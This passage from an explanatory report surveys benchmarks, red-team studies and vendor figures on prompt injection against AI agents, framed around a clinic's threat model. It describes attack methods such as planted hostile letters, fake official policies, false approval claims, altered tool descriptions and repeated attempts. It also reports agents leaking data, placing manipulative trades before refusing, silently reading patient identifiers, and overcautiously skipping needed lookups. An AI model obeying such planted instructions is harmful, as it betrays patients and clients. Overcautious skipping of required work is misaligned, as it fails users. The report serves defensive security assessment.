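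The first row gives the chance for one person and one message, so the clinic should raise it if the attacker can write to the whole staff or keep trying. It should also raise the approval figure if the same person handled an earlier step, as with the forged letter. For an action that nobody can undo, such as mailing out a patient's record, the clinic can set the chance of approval to 100%. If the resulting risk is too high, the action needs a control that doesn't depend on the receptionist.

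## Tests in simulated workplaces

In the forged letter's second step, the clinic's agent reads the letter and proposes mailing out a record. The 50% probability for this step is still invented. To measure it without exposing real patients' records to attack, the clinic could build a copy of its office with made-up patients, plant a hostile letter in one of the files, and count how often the agent obeys. Many published attack success rates for agents come from tests like this.

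### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides four simulated workplaces that other researchers have reused many times. Each has its own data, such as an inbox, a calendar and files, and tools that read or change the data. The agent gets a legitimate user task, such as counting the day's appointments. The researchers plant text in the data the agent will need, meant to make it carry out a different task, called the injection task, such as sending a security code to an outsider.

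After each run, ordinary software inspects the agent's answer and compares the workplace before and after. It checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded. In a simulated clinic, the user task might be to move Ana's check-up to Thursday, and the injection task might be to email another patient's record to an outside address. The software would then check whether Ana has a Thursday slot and whether the record is in the sent mail.

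The first version paired every user task with every injection task in the same workplace, which gave 629 test cases.

| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

Some other benchmarks use a language model to judge whether an agent behaved well. Debenedetti and his co-authors avoided this because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. However, their own checks catch only the harm somebody thought to specify. For example, a check that covered only the calendar and the sent mail would miss a lie told to the receptionist.

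### Usefulness and security

AgentDojo has three main measures, and each has a different denominator or a different idea of success:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is reached.

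The last two figures don't have to add up to 100%, because an agent that reads a hostile message and stops working has failed the user without obeying the attacker. At the clinic, Ana would still not have her appointment, and an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the clinic would have succeeded. Most of the models tested in 2024 lost between 10 and 25 percentage points of utility under attack.

A low attack success rate can also be a sign that a model is incompetent. In 2024, more capable models were generally easier to attack, probably because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to do it. Reports of attack success should therefore include benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the model completes when it is not under attack.

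Attack success also varied widely, which averages across workplaces don't show. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, where outsiders had written much of what the agent read. They never succeeded on one travel task that required two unrelated actions, booking an expensive hotel and emailing out the user's personal details. The agent often did only one, which counted as a failed attack.

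One defence had the agent choose its tools before it read any outside text. This lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%, mostly because many user tasks only involved reading data, while the attacker needed to change something. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. The clinic's agent would often be in this position, since it needs to open records and send mail.

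AgentDojo tests only part of a staged attack. The researchers place the hostile text where the agent will come across it during the task, and no human reviews the agent's actions. For the forged letter, the test covers only the second step, after staff have filed the letter and before the receptionist sees the approval request. AgentDojo also does not simulate a clinic, although other researchers have built tests for health care and finance.

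### The same model against new attacks

An attack success rate depends on both the model and the attack. CAISI demonstrated this with the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo.

CAISI first fixed bugs in AgentDojo and added more serious injection tasks. The new tasks involved running an untrusted program on the user's computer, sending out large amounts of the user's data, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user had a meeting with. The agent often carried out all three kinds of task.

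CAISI then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of Workspace user tasks, then tested them on held-back Workspace tasks to check that they worked beyond the tasks used to develop them. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack on the same model.

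The new attacks also worked in the Slack, Travel and Banking environments, which the red-teamers had not used to develop them. An attacker may therefore be able to practise in one setting and succeed in another they know little about. If the clinic's forger can access the same model, he could set up an imitation office and refine his letter there before sending it.

The 81% isn't an upper limit, because a different team might have found a stronger attack. It also comes from an old model, and newer ones resist attacks much better. The size of the jump from 11% still matters, because anyone who had relied on the lower figure would have underestimated the risk from a skilled attacker by a factor of about seven.

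### One attempt and 25 attempts

A language model's output is partly random, so an agent may ignore an attack once and obey it the next time. CAISI tried five injection tasks once each and found an average attack success rate of 57%. After 25 attempts at each attack, the average rose to 80%.

This is a smaller increase than one might expect. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 25 would be

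$$1-(1-0.57)^{25} \approx 0.9999999993.$$

If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, all 25 would fail less than once in a billion times. CAISI's attacks still failed 20% of the time, so the chance can't have been 57% for all of them.

This could happen if, for example, four of the five tasks each had a 71.25% chance of success per attempt and the fifth never succeeded. The average success rate would be 57% after one attempt. After 25 attempts, the first four would almost certainly have succeeded and the fifth would still have failed, so the average would be 80%. CAISI's results needn't have followed this pattern, but they must have included some attacks that rarely worked. An attack with a 17% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 25 independent attempts about 99% of the time. Since the average failure rate was still 20% after 25 attempts, nearly a fifth of the cases must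 have had a chance below 17% per attempt.

The clinic therefore can't tell from the 57% what a persistent attacker would achieve. He might need only a second email to trigger some actions, but fail to trigger others even if he wrote every day for a month. The clinic needs a separate success rate for each action, measured over about as many attempts as a real attacker could make before somebody noticed.

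### Frequency and severity

CAISI's five tasks also differed greatly in how much damage they would do. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger. The others were running a malicious program, sending out a login code, sending phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day, and stealing and deleting the user's five largest files, then demanding a ransom. The file theft had a low success rate, but CAISI pointed out that such a harmful attack still needs attention. The malicious program had a high success rate and could enable a wide range of further attacks.

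An average attack success rate can mislead the clinic. Suppose a test has equal numbers of two attacks, one that tries to make the agent wrongly send a routine appointment reminder and one that tries to make it leak a record. Against one agent, the reminder attack succeeds 10% of the time and the leak attack never does. Against a second agent, the rates are reversed. Both agents have an attack success rate of 5%. The clinic could tolerate the first agent's errors, but it shouldn't give the second agent access to its records.

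Reporting the rate for each action, along with what the action does and whether anyone can reverse it, is more informative than multiplying each rate by a severity score and adding up the results. The sum would distinguish the two agents, but somebody would have to make up the severity scores, and many minor errors could outweigh a leaked diagnosis. The clinic's table of attack paths already lists what each action does and whether anyone can reverse it, so the clinic could add a column of measured rates.

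### Attacks written by software

Red-teamers are expensive, and automated attacks allow many more tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in June 2026, compared two methods on 80 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo's four workplaces. The first, GCG, needs the model's weights to calculate which changes to a string of text make the model more likely to obey. The resulting strings are mostly gibberish. The second, TAP, only needs to send text to the model and read its replies. One language model writes attacks in ordinary language, another scores the agent's response, and the software keeps revising the most promising attempts.

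The best version of TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the best version of GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time. In a smaller test, random changes worked about as well as the ones GCG calculated from the model's weights. So having the weights helped the attacker less than one might expect, at least with this method and amount of computing.

GPT-5 was much harder to attack. TAP's success rate was 4.7% when it looked for one attack that would work across many tasks, and 4.5% when it wrote an attack for each pair of tasks. But the general attacks succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs, and the specific ones on only about 14%. A clinic that looked only at the average success rate would miss that the specific attacks worked fairly reliably on a few pairs, while the general ones worked occasionally on many.

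The researchers describe the 30% as success over four independent attempts, but four attempts with an average success rate of 4.7% could succeed on at most 18.8% of the pairs. They ran the search four times and tested each resulting attack six times, so the 30% presumably counts every pair for which at least one of the 24 trials succeeded.

The results also depended on which model wrote the attacks. When GPT-5-mini wrote the general attacks on GPT-5, 0.4% succeeded, compared with 4.7% when GPT-5 wrote them. A model's published score can therefore become outdated even if the model doesn't change, because attackers get access to better models. The models writing the attacks sometimes refused, and sometimes wrote an attack that warned the target it was an attack.

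The scoring model also made many mistakes. Of the attempts against GPT-5 that it rated as successful, only 29.4% had achieved the attacker's goal. These errors didn't affect the final results, which came from AgentDojo's ordinary software checks, but they support Debenedetti's decision not to use a language model as the judge.

CAISI's attacks had carried over easily between workplaces, but TAP's general attacks on GPT-5 did not. Their success rate fell to zero in Travel, a workplace the researchers had kept out of the search. GCG's attacks transferred poorly between models. Those developed on Qwen3-4B succeeded up to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but only 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

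Relying on this barrier would be risky for the clinic, because an attacker who can pay for access to the clinic's model can practise on it directly. The barrier is more useful if the attacker doesn't know which model the clinic uses, or if the supplier has trained its own model and doesn't let outsiders query it.

A near-zero success rate for one family of attacks may not hold for another. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) found that models carried out planted instructions in 2.4% of cases when the instructions called for immediate action, but in 16.5% when they depended on a later event.

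### Defences that had looked strong

Researchers often test a new defence on a fixed list of old attacks that weren't designed to defeat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead attacked 12 published defences with methods tailored to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations. The tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

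The researchers had several methods, including a search similar to TAP and a language model that learned from its successes and failures. For each defence, they chose the method that seemed most promising and gave it plenty of computing power. Some of the 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks. These are the results for seven aimed at prompt injection.

| Defence | How it is supposed to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
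|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard | A separate model filters out suspicious text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Also a separate filter | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

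Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The rows don't rank the defences, because Nasr's team generally followed each defence's original test, and those tests differed.

The filters failed partly because many successful attacks looked like ordinary office text. A filter strict enough to block them would also block many legitimate messages. At the clinic, it might reject a real laboratory's letter because the letter asks staff to do something. Adding more filters didn't solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against careless attackers, so the clinic could reasonably use one as long as nothing important depends on it.

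The study gave its attackers advantages that a stranger writing to the clinic might lack. They could make many attempts, and those attacking a filter saw its confidence score after each one. The clinic's attacker would only see whether he got a reply. But he could practise on his own copy of a public filter, and the 76% success rate against MELON came from an attack that had no information about the defence. I think the results are good evidence that these defences can't stop a capable attacker, but weaker evidence about how often an ordinary criminal would get through.

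None of the 12 defences in the study enforces a policy on each tool call from outside the model, the way CaMeL and ToolFence do, so the study doesn't show that every kind of defence fails.

People also found attacks that the automated search missed. Nasr's team ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of defended scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison is uneven because hundreds of people were competing against one search method. But a real attack can come from anyone, so a defender has to worry about the most skilled attackers.

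A test like this can prove that a defence is broken, but not that it is secure. An adaptive attack may fail because the defence is good or because the attacker wasn't good enough. A failed attack is stronger evidence of security when the attackers knew how the defence worked and had a lot of time, so a report that leaves out these details is of little use.

### Developers' figures for current models

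Developers publish some of these measurements in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. The percentages are hard to compare because the attacks, the workplaces and the number of attempts vary. These are Anthropic's figures for several models from 2026.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
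| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

Opus 4.6's results depended heavily on the setting, according to figures VentureBeat reported from the system card of February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded, even without added safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, an attacker who kept trying usually succeeded. A supplier could truthfully quote either result, so the clinic should ask for the one from the setting most like that of its own agent, which reads strangers' messages and can act on them.

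The benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside security company, gives a more useful comparison because the number of attempts is the same. According to The Decoder, the attack success rate fell by more than half between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Newer models aren't better at everything, however. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's score of 2.6% on Gray Swan's benchmark was a record when the model came out. But on safety tests for coding and computer use, Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview.

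No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which is a strong result but doesn't rule out risk. If the scenarios were a random sample of similar attacks, a true attack success rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. A new kind of attack could succeed more often.

Digital Applied (2026) cites a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Fable 5 as a coding agent, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Attackers made 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.41% is probably a share of attempts, because even one successful scenario would exceed 0.41% unless there were more than 240 scenarios. On that reading, attacks succeeded an average of 0.82 times per scenario. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one would succeed in about 56% of scenarios. If the successes were concentrated in a few vulnerable scenarios, that share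 could be below 1%. The clinic would need to know which case is closer to the truth before being much reassured by the figure.

OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol were 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier results for GPT-5.6 also had more failures when attacks arrived through tools and outside content.

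The 2.87% figure matters most to the clinic because the clinic's likely attackers can't log in. If 2.87% is the chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, an attacker would have about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. If it is the chance of success after many attempts, GPT-6 Sol is far more secure than the 52% suggests.

PromptArmor, a security company, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only one it knows of with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has an interest in advertising strong attacks. If the claim is right, though, finding no successful attacks on this model in another benchmark may only mean that the benchmark's attacks are too weak.

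Some of these figures are a little old. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed a newer version of Fable in November. The clinic should check the exact version its supplier uses and check again after every update.

Replacing the invented 50% with Opus 5's 2.0% would make the forged letter 25 times less likely to succeed. But this assumes that the forger is no better than Gray Swan's attackers and that a filed letter is no more convincing than the text in their benchmark. The clinic could test the second assumption in its simulated office, but it would need many trials. If one attack failed 25 times in a row, its true success rate could still be about 11%. The clinic would need roughly 300 failures in a row to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%, and that result would apply only to that attack.

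## Tests in health care and finance

In AgentDojo's simulated bank and offices, an attack counts as successful when the agent sends, pays or changes something as the attacker wanted. An agent in health care or finance can also do harm that this check would miss, so a threat model for these fields needs entries for that harm too.

Opening a record is one of them. A hospital employee who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity has done something wrong even if he never tells anyone, but the clinic has so far treated opening a record as a step towards a leak. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA generally requires organisations to use and disclose no more patient information than they need for a given purpose. This "minimum necessary" standard exempts treatment, and organisations apply it by deciding what each job role may see, without reviewing every lookup. An agent that opens a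 record it doesn't need may not have broken the law, but a clinic can reasonably hold software to a stricter rule.

Mistakes in these fields can also look like professional judgement. If a hijacked agent emails a record to a stranger, the stranger's address appears in the sent mail, but a report in which it writes the wrong diagnosis looks like any other.

Both fields also have rules on who may authorise what. A stockbroker can't normally trade a client's shares without the client's permission, and an agent that reads that somebody approved a trade can't easily check whether that's true. Trades and payments usually can't be reversed once they settle. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add in *When AI Meets Wall Street* that the outputs of financial AI often trigger further automatic steps, such as blocking a transaction or approving credit, so the effects of a small manipulation can grow before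 anyone checks it.

### Reading without disclosing

In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) tested how often medical agents look up a patient's identity when they don't need it. They generated 100 synthetic patients and gave each agent three tools. Two returned clinical information and laboratory results without identifying details. The third returned ten identifiers, such as the patient's name, address and passport number, and its description included an instruction to use it only when a task required them. Each identifier was a canary, a made-up value that the researchers could search for in the agent's answer.

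Five of the nine tasks, such as staging kidney disease, needed only clinical data, while the other four, such as verifying a date of birth, needed an identifier. The researchers framed the requests in seven ways, including a plain question, claims of urgency or seniority, instructions to ignore privacy rules, and an unsupported claim that someone had approved every tool call. They also gave the agent one of four sets of standing instructions. One pushed it to use every tool, one set no boundary, one told it to avoid identifying data unless strictly necessary, and the strictest was an institutional policy that restricted the identity tool. They ran 22,000 trials for each model and phrasing of the prompts.

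The table covers the five tasks that needed no identifiers and leaves out the instructions that pushed the agent to use every tool. Each row is based on 10,500 trials.

| Model | Looked up identifiers unnecessarily | Did so and left them out of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

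Most of the framings were designed to make the agent misbehave, so these averages don't reflect ordinary use. With a plain request, DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-OSS looked up identifiers in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials. The range was 43% to 76% when the user claimed that someone had already approved the tool calls.

The strictest policy reduced unnecessary lookups by these three models to between 1.3% and 6.7% of trials. But between 48% and 93% of the remaining lookups were what Lee and colleagues call silent access, meaning none of the identifiers appeared in the answer. The models weren't necessarily hiding anything, since a good answer about kidney disease wouldn't normally include a passport number. A clinic therefore needs to check the access log, as well as what its agent writes, to know what the agent has read.

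A check before each lookup worked well. The researchers took 5,188 lookups that DeepSeek had proposed under the strictest policy and asked Claude Opus 4.8 whether each one was necessary. Opus blocked all 1,356 unnecessary lookups and wrongly blocked 0.6% of the 3,832 necessary ones. A simple rule based on the type of task made no mistakes, but it used the researchers' own labels for which tasks needed identifiers, and they gave Opus the same criterion. A clinic whose requests are harder to sort would probably see more errors.

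Too much caution also causes problems. Opus never made an unnecessary lookup, but under the milder privacy instruction it skipped 15.4% of the lookups that tasks required. At the clinic, an agent like this might fail to verify Ana's date of birth before discussing her appointment.

The attacker in all these trials was the user, and nobody planted text in a record. The clinic can therefore use the results to assess the threat from a dishonest employee, or someone with an employee's login, but not from a stranger who sends an email.

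### Changing a diagnosis

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) tested several kinds of attacker on one application, which writes medical reports and, for some patients, estimates the probability of Covid-19. A logged-in user could alter the request on its way to the server. Someone able to write in a patient's notes could put hostile text there. Someone able to edit the library of reference X-rays could add hostile text to the entries the application retrieves for comparison. Kearns wrote 20 scenarios for each route and ran each scenario once on five small, cheap models.

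In the original design, one agent had every tool and all the data. The redesign split the work among several agents, gave each one only the tools and data it needed, and assembled the prompts on the server, where users couldn't alter them. Each percentage below is out of 100 attempts.

| Route | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Altered request | 59% | Not tested, because the route no longer exists |
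| Reference X-ray library | 31% | 10% |
| Patient's notes | 42% | 25% |

The redesign worked much better against some kinds of attack than others. Attempts to leak data, misuse tools or replace the report succeeded 21.7% of the time against the original design and 2.5% against the redesign, which never disclosed a patient's record. Attempts to change the diagnosis still succeeded 40.0% of the time, down from 58.8%. When the hostile text was in the patient's notes, these attempts succeeded 23 times out of 30 against the original design and 22 out of 30 against the redesign. Of the 35 attacks that still worked, 32 changed the Covid-19 result.

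An attacker can change a diagnosis without getting the agent to make a forbidden tool call, just as an attacker can put a false statement in a permitted email. The agent also has to read the doctor's notes, so text posing as a doctor's note reaches it as information it is meant to use. The 25% figure for patients' notes is partly a result of how the test was set up, because only 30 of those 100 attempts were aimed at the diagnosis. If all of them had been, the figure might have been closer to 73%.

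Kearns scored the results alone, knew which design had produced each one, and sorted the attacks by aim after seeing the outcomes. This could have distorted a small difference, but it probably doesn't explain a gap between 2.5% and 40%. Kearns suggests having ordinary software insert the result from the X-ray analysis program after the model has written the report, so that hostile text can't change that result. Nobody has tested this in the application yet.

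Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, used 591 medical exam questions to test whether having several agents discuss a case works as a safeguard. To each case they added a passage arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer. Among the questions the system had answered correctly without the passage, they measured the share whose answer changed to the one the passage argued for. Changes to other wrong answers did not count.

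With Qwen3.8-27B, the attacks changed 28.7% of correct answers when the model worked alone, and 26.8% and 21.7% in two multi-agent systems. With Llama-3.3-70B, they changed 52.2% when the model worked alone and 60.9% in the one multi-agent system tested.

The agents read the same record, so a passage that fools one is likely to fool the others. In the Llama teams, a majority of agents agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack and in almost two thirds under attack.

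When Sakib and colleagues asked a model that had followed a hostile passage the narrower question of whether the patient's findings supported it, the model rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of cases. They used this result to build a defence that separates findings, such as symptoms and test results, from judgements, such as diagnoses and advice. The defence removes any judgement the findings don't support, then has the system decide again. With this defence, the attacks changed only 3.7% to 7.4% of correct answers.

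However, an attacker who could see the answer and rewrite his text up to five times still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases. The defence also treats the findings as true, so it can't detect a false laboratory value. And it discards some good advice. In one test, a truthful note from experts raised accuracy from 89% to 98%, but accuracy fell to 93% with the defence on.

### Financial tasks that execute

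In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 31 simulated financial workplaces, based on real regulatory cases, where agents do jobs such as approving loans and reviewing international transfers. Each workplace has permission checks, compliance rules, an audit log and a database that the agent can change. The researchers defined 107 weaknesses, such as ways to get a fraudulent application approved or hide an action from auditors. An attack succeeds only if the agent's tool call, the resulting change in the database and the conversation all meet the conditions for one of these weaknesses, so an agent that only says it would approve a bad loan hasn't failed the test.

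Financial compliance professionals and security researchers wrote the first attacks together. Language models then produced variations, which security experts checked by hand. Applying eight techniques to each weakness produced 856 attacks. All of them arrive as user requests, so the attacker is a dishonest customer or employee.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Weaknesses that at least one technique exploited |
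|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 42.3% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| Gemini-Flash-Preview | 23.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

The right-hand column matters more if the attacker can keep trying. Haiku resisted slightly more attacks than Sonnet, but an attacker who tried all eight techniques would find more weaknesses in Haiku.

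Yang and colleagues sort the techniques into three groups. Averaged over the ten models, prompt injection succeeded 27.3% of the time, jailbreaking 27.1%, and attacks adapted to finance, which impersonate authority or appeal to emotion, 26.3%. They describe the finance-adapted attacks as consistently more effective than technical ones, but these averages don't support that. Success rates varied more between individual techniques, from 21.5% for encoding a request to disguise it to 33.2% for asking the model to play a role.

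Attacks also succeeded about twice as often in insurance (34%) as in credit (17%). Yang's team suggest this is because credit decisions follow clear numerical thresholds, while insurance decisions leave more room for judgement. The explanation is plausible, but their list of credit jobs includes a reviewer of insurance claims and an investment adviser, so the comparison is a weak test of it.

Ready-made filters did poorly. LLaMA Guard 4 caught the most attacks (61%) but also flagged 30% of legitimate requests. Its predecessor flagged 44% of legitimate requests and only 37% of attacks.

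### Trades that are almost what the user asked for

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested agents against both dishonest users and outsiders who plant content. Their platform imitates more than 50 services, including PayPal and the stockbroker Robinhood. Red-teaming software had up to ten rounds to refine each attack against an agent running GPT-5.1. The researchers kept the attacks that worked and replayed them on other agents. They then used software to check what had happened in the simulated service, such as whether a payment had gone through. Several of the researchers work at Virtue AI, a security company.

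The finance part has 200 attacks by dishonest users, 200 by outsiders and 200 ordinary tasks. These are the results for some of the agents.

| Agent software and model | Dishonest user succeeded | Outsider succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.0% | 54.8% | 92.4% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 51.5% | 40.4% | 97.7% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 26.0% | 26.2% | 92.8% |
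| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0% | 60.0% | 95.1% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 11.0% | 15.5% | 96.5% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5% | 7.1% | 94.9% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 4.0% | 0.6% | 97.1% |

A clinic or bank has to test its agent against both outsiders and dishonest users, because resisting one doesn't guarantee resisting the other. Gemini was the most vulnerable to outsiders but resisted dishonest users better than GPT-5.2 did. The software around the model also matters. Dishonest users succeeded half as often when GPT-5.2 ran in OpenClaw instead of OpenAI's software.

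The outsider in these tests is stronger than the stranger who writes to the clinic because he can sometimes alter the descriptions of the agent's tools, like the attacker in ToolFence's threat model. Attacks on GPT models in OpenAI's software succeeded 47% to 55% of the time when they changed only these descriptions, and 1% to 4% of the time when they changed only ordinary content, such as web pages and messages. The lower range is relevant to an attacker who can only send the clinic a letter, although he might do better by tuning the letter to the clinic's model.

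Attack success also depended on how closely the harmful action resembled the user's request. Averaged over nine agents, attacks that inflated the size of a trade succeeded 40.7% of the time, and those that swapped buying and selling succeeded 38.5%. Attempts to sell everything and send the money away succeeded only 3.2% of the time. Stopping an inflated trade requires checking individual values, as ToolFence does.

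An agent can also refuse too late. In OpenAI's software, 97 of the 200 attacks by dishonest users failed against GPT-5.2, but in about a quarter of those failures the agent had already taken harmful actions, 3.6 on average. The share was about 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, GPT-5.2 placed four manipulative trades and sent a misleading email before it stopped. The attack success rate doesn't include these cases, even though a real broker couldn't undo the trades. If each order were held for a few minutes, a late refusal could still prevent some trades.

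Good results in finance don't carry over to medicine. In DTap's medical tests of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, 51.7% of attacks by outsiders succeeded, as did 75.1% of attacks by dishonest users. Chen and colleagues found that agents were comparatively good at protecting private data but often went along with unnecessary tests, expensive drugs and inflated bills. With GPT-5.4, dishonest users got the agent to ignore a patient's allergy in 83.3% of attempts. As in Kearns's application, the harmful output resembles what a doctor might reasonably write.

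### Documents that look official

In the finance tests, the red-teaming software kept converging on text that looked like technical documentation, a compliance policy, a regulation or an internal memo. Chen's team conclude that agents defer to such documents because they have learned to treat them as legitimate limits on their actions.

Other results fit this explanation. In Lee and colleagues' study, a false claim of approval led to far more unnecessary lookups than a plain request did. The attacks that still worked after Kearns's redesign were most often disguised as clinicians' decisions. In the exam questions, a note claiming that a team of specialists agreed still succeeded against the best existing defence in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama.

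FinVault is an exception, since impersonating authority worked 25% of the time there, slightly less often than the average technique. FinVault's attacks came from a fixed list, whereas DTap's software could revise a false policy until it worked. But DTap's software started with a library of known strategies and practised on a single model, which may have influenced the attacks it ended up using. Agents are probably vulnerable to official-looking text, but its effect seems to depend a lot on how well the attacker writes it.

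An agent can't ignore all policies, because it has to follow the real ones. The clinic could instead keep approvals in a system that only authorised staff can write to, and have ordinary software check that system before the agent acts. A letter claiming that a doctor had approved the release of Ana's record would then have no effect unless the approval was also in the system.

### Which results can be compared

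The studies assume different attackers and count different things as success.

| Study | Attacker | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | A dishonest user | The agent looks up identifiers it doesn't need |
| Kearns | A dishonest user, someone who writes in a patient's notes, or someone who edits a reference source | The output changes in the way the attacker intended |
| Sakib and colleagues | Someone who adds a passage to a record | A correct answer changes to the attacker's wrong one |
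| Yang and colleagues | A dishonest user | The agent makes a forbidden change in the workplace |
| Chen and colleagues | A dishonest user, or an outsider who plants content or alters tool descriptions | The simulated service shows that the attacker reached his goal |

Percentages from different rows of this table aren't comparable. A figure of 10% might be the rate of needless lookups in one study and of fraudulent loans in another. Comparisons within a study are safer when the attacks stay the same and only one thing changes, as when Sakib's team compared one agent with several.

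Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the only model in both sets of finance results, and dishonest users succeeded against it at similar rates, 7.4% in FinVault and 5.5% in DTap. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but it could be a coincidence because the attacks were different, and DTap's dishonest users could plant content as well as type requests.

Only Kearns compared a hostile note in a patient's file with a poisoned reference source in the same application. Attacks through the reference source were less successful, and the redesign helped more against them. They could still be more dangerous, because a hostile note affects one patient, while a poisoned reference entry can affect every patient whose X-ray resembles it.

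### Synthetic patients and accounts

None of these tests took place in a working hospital or bank. Kearns came closest by reproducing the design of an existing application, but filled it with synthetic patients. Synthetic settings are enough to show that a type of attack can work, and probably that one design is safer than another. They are much less useful for predicting how often an attack would succeed in a real institution, where the rate could be higher or lower.

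Some real institutions would be harder to attack than the simulated ones. A bank may have spending limits, a second person who approves large payments, and staff who look for fraud, and the simulations include only some of these controls. Other institutions would be easier to attack because their sensitive data is less separated. Lee and colleagues kept identifiers behind a separate tool, but real doctors' notes often contain names and dates of birth, so an agent may read them without a lookup that anyone could block. Real records are also longer than exam questions and spread across many notes, which could bury a hostile passage or make it harder to check.

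The medical tests also stop before a doctor reads the result, so they don't measure how often doctors would notice an altered diagnosis. Suppose attacks change the diagnosis in 40% of reports, as they did in Kearns's redesign. If doctors caught nine out of ten altered reports, 4% of attacks would lead to an unnoticed wrong diagnosis. If busy doctors relied on the report, the figure would be closer to 40%.

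## Competitions and live trials with human attackers

Small teams of researchers, or the software they ran, wrote most of the attacks in the simulated offices, hospitals and banks, but anyone who can message a deployed agent can attack it. The security company Gray Swan has run two public competitions that come closer to these conditions, with prizes for successful attacks on agents. In a separate study, researchers gave agents working mailboxes and spent two weeks trying to misuse the agents.

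### The 2025 competition

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 language models in 44 simulated jobs. The UK AI Security Institute helped fund and judge the contest, which had $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attempts, of which over 60,000 succeeded.

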